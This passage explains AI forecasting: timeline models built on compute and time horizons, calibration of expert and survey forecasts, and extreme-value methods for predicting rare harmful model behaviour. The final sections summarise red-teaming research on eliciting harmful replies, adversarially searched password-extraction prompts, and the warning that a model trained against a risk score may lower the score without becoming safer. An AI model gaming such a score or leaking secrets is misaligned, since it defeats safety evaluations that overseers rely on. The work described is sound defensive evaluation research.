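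Forecasters had used this idea before. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and gave a median date of 2050. Her estimates of the compute required spanned many orders of magnitude. Dividing such a range by the growth rate converts it into years. For example, an 80% range of ten orders of magnitude corresponds to ten years if effective compute grows tenfold every year, but twenty if it grows tenfold every two years. An error in the growth rate therefore changes both the centre and the width of the forecast. A later model by Tom Davidson originally gave a median of 2040, which moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s when the model was updated for faster growth in compute and algorithms.

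The AI Futures Model estimates the compute requirement from METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the human brain. It still samples a present doubling time, a required horizon and a degree of acceleration, but it measures each doubling in effective compute rather than months. It then uses projections of compute, staff and AI assistance to estimate when that effective compute will be reached. The main milestone is now the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

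With Lifland's median parameters, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model gave January 2027 with accelerating horizons and September 2028 without. About two years of the five-year difference from the accelerating version come from AI assistance having a smaller effect before the milestone. Slower growth in compute and staff, limits on compute for experiments, and new parameter estimates add about a year each. The AI Futures Project says these changes to the model altered its views more than new evidence did. The old 80% range included the new date, but a forecaster who varied only the old model's parameters would have had little reason to move the central estimate by five years.

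Early dates depend most on the degree of acceleration and the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was 2029. Removing acceleration moved it to 2034, and also shortening the doubling time to four months brought it back to 2030. The required horizon matters more in slow runs. On an exponential trend, making the required horizon ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, which take 8 months if the doubling time is 2.5 months and 30 months if it is 9. The latest dates therefore come from runs with slow doubling, a long required horizon and little acceleration.

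Part of the late tail comes from Lifland's adjustment to the simulation's results. With his parameters, the simulation gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062 for the arrival of an automated coder. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model's forecast and was glad he did.

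The new model also has correlations between parameters, including those that determine how quickly AI gets better at coding and at choosing research directions. AI's acceleration of research after full automation grows at least as explosively as in the old model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs with a superhuman coder in 2027. A rapid takeoff is therefore more likely in the model if the superhuman coder arrives early. Kokotajlo was not sure this was right, because a later arrival would give companies more time to accumulate computing power, which could make the takeoff faster.

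### The 2026 updates

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the reasons included METR's new task suite and results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut the median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

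A simple exponential calculation shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the old values give 68 months and the new ones give 43. The shorter doubling time accounts for about three quarters of the difference. The full model's median moved less, by about a year and a half, but that is still a large shift for three months of evidence.

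In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which its forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form, the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The remaining time is

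5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] = 21 months

This largely avoids the uncertainty about the required horizon. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, adds only three and a half months to the forecast. The present uplift is now the larger source of uncertainty. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for it is 1.04, based on a METR study that probably underestimated it, while a survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, these values give forecasts of 44 and 13 months. Better measurements of the present uplift would narrow that range, but testing today's models cannot establish what horizon an automated coder needs.

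The three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasters combined them in a weighted average. The agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but it is weak evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The medians moved slightly earlier.

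Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, thought the combined model was too confident. With his parameters, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of a date after 2035. Even his wider distribution assumes development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of the actual date would also need to allow for governments or companies slowing development, so it would put more probability on late dates.

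## How wide forecasters make their intervals

When there is too little data to estimate a mean and a variance, forecasters have to choose both by judgment, as Lifland and Jurkovic did for most of their model. Few people can state a variance directly, so survey designers usually ask for several percentiles, which analysts convert into a full capability distribution. This distribution describes one person's belief about a future system or the pooled beliefs of a group. People who forecast AI tend to make their intervals too narrow. Their central estimates have often been wrong too, though not always in the same direction.

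### From three answers to a full curve

The research group AI Impacts runs a series of large surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, with answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Half of them gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

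Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This is a skewed curve for positive quantities, and for a waiting time t its density is

f(t) ∝ t^(k−1) exp(−t/θ)

with mean kθ and variance kθ². Two parameters can't usually match three answers exactly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, describes a least-squares fit, meaning that k and θ minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the answers.

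Answers between 10% and 90% don't specify the tails, so the analyst's choice of curve determines them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a pooled forecast from 2019 in which human-level machine intelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107, or 15, 41 and 88 years after the survey. Suppose a single forecaster had given these dates. A gamma curve through the 10th and 90th percentiles has k = 2.44 and θ = 19.4 years. Its median is 41 years, so it matches all three dates. A lognormal curve through the same two percentiles has a median of 36 years.

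| Arrival | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 0.12% | 0.0013% |
| Within 5 years | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| After more than 200 years | 0.09% | 0.67% |
| After more than 300 years | 0.0009% | 0.11% |

Arrival within two years is almost 90 times as likely under the gamma as under the lognormal. As t approaches zero, the probability of arrival by time t shrinks like a power of t under the gamma, but faster than any power under the lognormal. The lognormal gives more probability to long waits, because its tail falls more slowly than the gamma's exponential tail. Researchers who need these probabilities should ask forecasters for them directly, for example the chance of arrival within two years.

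In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's answers. The pooled results hardly changed. This is reassuring about the middle of the forecast, where the answers lie, but outside that range the flexible curves are also guesses.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect on the middle of the forecasts. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to name either years or probabilities. Those who named years gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while those who named probabilities put the same point 34 years away. The pooled 50% date was 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, that date was 2116. Respondents' stated percentiles don't include this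 kind of error, because each person saw only one wording.

### Uncertainty within and between forecasts

To pool the forecasts, Grace and colleagues averaged the individual curves at each date. The result is a mixture distribution. If N forecasters have equal weight, and forecaster i has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, the mixture has mean m̄ = Σmᵢ/N and variance

(1/N) Σ vᵢ + (1/N) Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The first term is the average uncertainty within each person's forecast, and the second is the disagreement between people. The formula comes from averaging the expected squares, vᵢ + mᵢ², and subtracting m̄². An analyst who only averages the means and variances leaves out the disagreement.

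For example, suppose two people forecast a time horizon. One expects 2 hours and the other 8, and each has a standard deviation of one doubling. The average variance is 1 squared doubling and the variance of the means is also 1, so an equal mixture of the two forecasts has a variance of 2. The mixture gives a 1.1% probability of a horizon above 32 hours, while a normal curve with the average mean and average variance gives only 0.13%.

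The correct variance still doesn't determine the far tail. A normal curve with a variance of 2 gives a 1.7% probability of more than 32 hours, which is fairly close to the mixture. For more than 128 hours it gives 0.020%, twelve times the mixture's 0.0016%. In both cases nearly all of the mixture's tail comes from the forecaster who expected 8 hours. With real panels, the tail likewise depends on the forecaster with the most extreme centre or the widest interval, so it can change with who is on the panel.

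It also matters whether the analyst takes the mean or the median of the probabilities. If nine experts give an event a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. Adamczewski said he used the median for convenience, because the pooled curve is the same whether one takes medians of the probabilities or of the years. But the choice can greatly change a tail probability, because a worried minority may have no effect on the median.

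Experts disagree widely. In a panel described by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quartile of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the US in 2040, while the bottom quartile expected 10%. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. Their forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at everything varied enormously, but when Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

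A larger survey doesn't reduce either term of the variance. The confidence band around the pooled curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people took part. That band shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, so anyone who uses it as a prediction interval for the date will be far too confident.

### Carlini's 90% ranges

In November 2024, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make about 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030 (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). Half of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and readers gave a probability for each. For the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. They could also sign up to be emailed a reminder of their predictions every January from 2026 to 2030.

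Three months later, Carlini showed in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that the ranges were too narrow, before any of them could be graded. One question was what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers could answer "0 to 100%", but they gave such narrow ranges that no value lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers will therefore be wrong whatever the answer is, when only a tenth should be.

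One such question doesn't prove overconfidence, because all the readers face the same outcome and even well-calibrated people will sometimes be wrong together. But if an average of a tenth of them are wrong per question, half or more can be wrong on at most one question in five. Carlini reports that readers were consistently overconfident across all the questions, which could not have happened if they were well calibrated.

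The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of how much wider the ranges should have been. Suppose each reader's belief is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so that a 90% range extends 1.64s either side of its centre, and suppose the centres are also normally distributed. If the value that falls inside the most ranges is inside only half of them, the centres must have a standard deviation of 2.4s. The variance between readers is then six times the variance within each reader's forecast, and the pooled distribution is 2.6 times as wide as one reader's. Readers who knew how much others disagreed with them, and took that disagreement seriously, would have given much wider ranges.

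We can't yet tell whether the ranges were also centred in the wrong place, because the first questions resolve in 2027. Carlini pointed out, though, that OpenAI's newly announced o3 model probably already scored above 90% on the contest question. His own error bars are very wide. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he writes that he wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways.

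The 2016 survey of researchers had a better record, but the check was easy to pass. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the panel's 90% intervals had failed only once when the magazine checked them. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. A panel's interval includes the disagreement between its members, which makes it wider than most individual ones. Also, an interval that runs to 2050 can't fail at its late end until 2050.

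### Forecasts that have met an outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the public and a panel called LEAP, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

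On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. With almost eight months of the year left, that was already above the public's median and, on a logarithmic scale, 89% of the way to the experts' median.

These forecasts were centred too low. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling time of 216 days, which is slower than even METR's long-run trend of 196 days for the 50% horizon. METR's doubling times since 2023 and since 2024, of 131 and 89 days, would have given about 6 and 11 hours. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was also late, at 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters. Reaching eight hours in the middle of 2030 would mean one doubling every three years from the Mythos result.

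These results can't show whether the panelists' intervals were too narrow, because a median doesn't measure an interval's width. An expert with a median of 3.4 hours and a 90th percentile of 12 hours may have been well calibrated.

Experts in LEAP gave 2050 as the median date for artificial general intelligence, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, on the condition that most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives an unconditional chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the median to about 2057. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panelists would judge that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, some of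 it from titotal, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose that scenario would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will, though their distributions are very different.

A different group did better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025. Most of these people were early in their careers and expected advanced AI soon.

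| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

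The benchmark errors go in both directions, so shifting the centre of every forecast by the same amount would not have removed them. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. About half of that error, on a logarithmic scale, came from the survey form's low starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The rest of the error arose because forecasters expected revenue to multiply by 3.4 and it multiplied by 4.8.

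Some forecasts have been too fast. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By contrast, the LEAP medians were too low, and Carlini's readers made their ranges too narrow. Since the direction of the error in the centre depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting, a forecaster without a track record should widen the interval rather than move its centre.

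### Learning the width from past errors

Forecasters with a track record can estimate the interval width from their past errors, using the same formula as for any other small sample. Epoch AI's comparison includes four benchmarks with percentage scores. Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so it helps to convert each score p to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], before subtracting the forecast from the outcome. The four errors are −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.03 for Cybench, 0.57 for OSWorld and 0.03 for FrontierMath. Their mean is 0.27 and their standard deviation is 0.68.

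Now suppose the same group gives a median of 50% for a new benchmark a year ahead. The forecast has log-odds of 0, so adding the mean error centres the interval on 0.27. The half-width of a 90% interval is

2.35 × 0.68 × √(1 + 1/4) = 1.79

where 2.35 is the critical value of the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Converted back to percentages, the interval runs from 18% to 89%. A forecaster who thinks that is too wide needs either more past forecasts or a reason to expect smaller errors this time. The mean error is smaller than its own standard error of 0.34, so these four cases can't establish that the group's centre was too low.

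If a forecaster has stated intervals in the past, we can use them to rescale the next one. For each past forecast, we divide the distance between the outcome and the median by the half-width of the stated interval. With nine past forecasts, multiplying the next half-width by the largest of the nine ratios gives an interval that contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. A 99% interval requires 99 past forecasts. Hardly anyone has graded that many forecasts about AI, so track records can correct the middle of a distribution long before they can correct its tail.

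Both methods assume that new errors come from the same distribution as the old ones. They fail when the pace of progress changes, because one change shifts every forecast in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster assumes that horizons double every seven months, but the doubling time falls to four. A one-year forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4, and a two-year forecast by a factor of 6. The forecaster could not have anticipated either error from past errors made during steady seven-month doubling. Similarly, the four benchmark errors amount to fewer than four independent observations, because they all come from 2025 and share whatever was unusual about that year.

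According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the January forecast of a 24-hour horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March. A lognormal through that forecast's 20th and 80th percentiles gives less than a 1% chance of exceeding 100 hours, but the author's revised guess was above 100 hours. Raising that chance to 10% without moving the median would have required nearly doubling the standard deviation. A forecaster who expects the pace to change at some point can't learn the size of the change from ordinary errors, and has to include the change as a separate possibility, as with the average over curves in the section on trends.

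### Planning on a broad distribution

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people planning around AI should adopt broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that experts disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that many equally informed people are wrong, though the others see more clearly about half the time. His second reason is that the experts' own forecasts are already broad. Even Kokotajlo, whom many regard as a leading advocate of short timelines, has an 80% interval that starts in 2027 and ends after 2050. Ord suggests a mixture of several experts' forecasts as a reasonable starting point, which amounts to using both terms of the variance formula.

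Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He wants governments to prepare much more for an early arrival, but he also thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

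Mixing forecasts can count the disagreement between forecasters twice. If they have already widened their distributions to allow for other people's views, adding the spread between them makes the mixture too wide. Forecasts that stay close to a personal view are suitable for mixing. One commenter on Ord's argument reported usually giving probabilities of this kind, so that people don't end up deferring to one another in a circle. After the commenter allowed for other people's opinions, the distribution was a bit wider and its median later.

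The same commenter accepted the broad distribution but thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter also thought work on short timelines has more leverage, because the near future is easier to plan for and the risks are greater if AI arrives soon. Such work usually remains useful if AI arrives late, whereas long-term projects are less useful if it arrives early.

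We can express this disagreement as a comparison of expected values. Let p be the chance that AI arrives early, and let r be the value of early-focused work in that case, divided by the value of long-term work if AI arrives late. If each kind of work is useless in the other case, early-focused work is better when pr > 1 − p. This means r must exceed 4 with Ord's 20% and 1 with the commenter's 50%. If early-focused work keeps half the value of long-term work when AI arrives late, the threshold at 20% falls to 2. The two probabilities refer to different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable, but people who agree on the width of the distribution can still disagree about what to do.

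Another commenter objected that Ord's milestone is too vague, because people could argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over. Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, makes the forecast depend on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which has little to do with the dangers he wants to plan for. Both kinds of milestone widen the intervals. Part of the spread between forecasters comes from a vague milestone meaning different events to different people. If the milestone is precise, the planner has to add the uncertain gap between it and the event that matters.

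## Forecasting rare model behaviour from the largest observations

The forecasts so far used all the data to estimate a centre and a width, then extended the resulting curve into the tail. A forecaster with hundreds or thousands of observations can instead fit a curve to only the few largest. Hydrologists estimate the size of rare floods this way.

AI developers have a similar problem when they test a model before release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred. The capability distribution here describes one system across queries, and the probability that the model shows a particular harmful behaviour in reply varies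 from query to query.

### Extreme value theory

Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw is at most x. The largest of n independent draws is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. The maximum usually grows with n, so to find its shape we have to subtract a location and divide by a scale that both depend on n. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, a suitable location is ln n, the level that one draw in n exceeds, and the scale can stay at 1:

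P(max ≤ ln n + z) = (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−z))

This limit is the Gumbel distribution. In the 1920s Maurice Fréchet, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found that only three shapes of limit are possible, whatever distribution the draws come from, provided that a limit exists. One formula covers all three:

G(z) = exp{−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)}

The shape parameter ξ determines the tail.

- As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution. Maxima from normal, lognormal and exponential distributions have this limit.
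- If ξ is positive, the limit is a Fréchet distribution, whose fat tail shrinks like a power of the distance with exponent 1/ξ. Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom has ξ = 0.2.
- If ξ is negative, the limit is a reversed Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end. Quantities with a hard maximum often have this limit.

A companion theorem describes all the observations above a high threshold u, and it is more useful for forecasting because a sample has only one maximum. For a large enough u,

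P(X > u + x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is a scale. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side is e^(−x/σ), so the logarithm of the tail probability falls in a straight line as x increases. With a positive ξ the line bends and flattens out, and with a negative ξ it plunges towards the upper end.

The theorems hold in the limit. They don't tell a forecaster how high the threshold has to be, or what ξ is.

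### From test queries to a deployment forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model's replies are partly random, so the same query can get a refusal on most tries and a harmful answer on a few. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. If a query's p is one in 100,000, the model would almost certainly pass an ordinary test on it, but p still measures how close the model came to failing.

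They convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The two logarithms map the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so the tail can continue in a straight line without reaching a limit. A p of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

Let S be the share of queries that score at least ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, which means that for high scores

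ln S = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. They estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest test scores. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Their paper prints this with the sign of b reversed. In terms of probabilities, −ln p shrinks as a power of n. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. That tenfold step multiplied −ln p by two thirds. Extending the straight line means multiplying by two thirds again for every further tenfold step. The forecast is then that one query in 10,000 has a p of at least 0.2%, one in 100,000 at least 1.7%, and one in a million at least 6.5%.

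Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with training, where a model's error follows a power law in the amount of compute used. Searching through more queries for a harmful answer is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This analogy is a good reason to try a straight line, but the line still has to be tested against data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

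For most of the tests, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics. They measured how likely several versions of Anthropic's Claude were to reply with one particular harmful sentence, a measurement that takes only a single pass through the model. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger samples.

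Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply if each query gets one answer, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). The worst-query forecasts covered 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times as many as in the sample. The aggregate forecasts went up to 500,000 queries, or 5,000 times the smallest sample. They simulated these larger sets by drawing some of the 100,000 queries more than once. The average error they report for aggregate risk is for samples of 1,000.

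In a separate test, researchers gave Claude multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, for example because it involved seeking power. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
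|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topics, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous topics, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous topics, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The baseline in the last column is a plug-in forecast based on all several hundred scores, and it predicted the tail less accurately than the forecast based on the ten highest. Its frequency forecasts for dangerous topics missed by an average factor of more than 4,000. With at least 100 observations, using Student's t to account for the unknown mean and variance would only about double the probability of a score four standard deviations out, so almost all of that error must come from assuming that the scores are normal.

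The line was also less likely to underestimate risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. It underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous topics 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. But the two methods did about equally well for averages over ten multiple-choice questions.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The detailed results are less impressive. They include an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, and in the paper's section on worst-query risk, only 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least three orders of magnitude on average.

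One fixed sentence is also a poor stand-in for harmful replies in general, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability in the test as the forecast. This is encouraging, but the simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

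A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects ten billion must extrapolate by a factor of ten million. Jones and colleagues argue that this only requires extending the line a little further on a logarithmic plot. But a bend too small to see over the first factor of 1,000 could matter a great deal over the next factor of 10,000.

### Ten scores and two shapes

A forecaster who fits only the tail doesn't need to estimate the mean and variance of all the scores, but must still estimate the tail's slope and shape from only ten points. Jones and colleagues treat the fitted slope as exact and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

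Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and ten of them score above −2.6, by these amounts:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.17, 0.25, 0.56

If ξ = 0, the best estimate of σ is the average of these distances, 0.136. If ξ = 0.5, the best estimate is 0.09. The probability of the ten scores under the two curves differs by less than 1%, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

Before comparing the shapes, we can allow for the unknown scale. With ξ = 0 and the usual prior, proportional to 1/σ, averaging e^(−x/σ) over the posterior for σ gives

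P(X > u + x | X > u) = (1 + x/(kσ̂))^(−k)

where k is the number of scores above the threshold and σ̂ is their average distance from it. This is the formula for a fat tail with ξ = 1/k. As with Student's t, averaging thin tails over an unknown width produces a fat one.

The table shows how many queries would have at least a given chance of eliciting the behaviour, assuming the share above the threshold is exactly 1%.

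| Elicitation probability | ξ = 0, σ = 0.136 | ξ = 0, σ unknown | ξ = 0.5, σ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016% | 1 in 430 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 450 |
| 0.046% (highest in the test) | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 2.1% | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 31,000 |

The curves for ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.5 nearly agree within the range of most of the data. At one query in a million, a thousand times rarer than a test of 1,000 queries can be expected to show, they differ by a factor of more than 150. They differ far more in how often they predict a query that elicits the behaviour half the time. A developer could expect never to see such a query if ξ = 0, but to see about 30 in a deployment of a million queries if ξ = 0.5.

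A forecaster who gives the two shapes equal weight gets a probability of 1 in 12,500 for the third row, almost all of it from the fat tail. The forecast depends on the weight given to the fat tail as much as the time-horizon forecasts depended on the weight given to the quadratic.

The forecast also depends on how the forecaster fits the line. Least squares, which Jones and colleagues use, gives 1 in 24,000 for the third row, because the single score at 0.56 flattens the line. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this method tends to overpredict when the tail really is straight. For ten scores from a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the average forecast equals the highest score one would expect from a deployment with 2.7 times as many queries. The typical error is much larger, equivalent to a factor of about 25 in the number of queries, even though the deployment is only about 20 times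 the size of the test.

More data would reduce the uncertainty in ξ only slowly, because its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. When ξ is near 0, ten scores give a standard error of 0.32, and reducing it to 0.1 requires 100. The developer could test 10,000 queries or use the top 100 scores from the original 1,000. The second option requires no new queries, but it includes scores from more ordinary queries, which may not follow the same curve as the extreme ones.

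Part of the problem would remain even if we knew that ξ = 0. Normal distributions belong to the Gumbel class, but their tails approach a straight line very slowly. If the scores were normal, a line with the correct slope at one query in a thousand would overstate the frequency by a factor of about seven where it predicts one in a million.

### Rare kinds of query

Sometimes the highest scores in deployment come from a kind of query that the test didn't include. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation deliberately in a game where a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% came from an algorithm that searches for text that defeats the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the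 line is fitted only to common prompts. If scores on common prompts don't predict scores on rare ones well, no choice of ξ can correct the line.

The same kind of underprediction occurs with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The line underpredicted the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on a test of 250 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Forecasts in Jones and colleagues' tests on synthetic queries were more often too high, but a developer can't assume that a forecast will overestimate the risk.

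Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that a line through the test scores would predict the highest deployment scores more accurately. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and, with a gentler version of the training, by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. Their score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. They checked longer replies and found no leaks.

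### Measuring further into the tail

A forecaster who can measure smaller probabilities directly doesn't have to extrapolate as far. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of any harmful reply to a query, rather than the chance of one fixed sentence. The method samples replies from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This requires 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model.

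Such small probabilities are common. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

Angell and colleagues also used another model to rewrite each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. The rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, and in one case raised it from about one in a million to 19%. A test set with one wording of each request can therefore miss much of the variation between queries. The researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large, and a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups, so the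 test provides little evidence about long extrapolations.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach the tail in steps. They generate prompts at random, keep those with the most severe results, and explore similar prompts to find worse ones. The tail probability is the product of the shares that pass each stage:

P(severe) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × …

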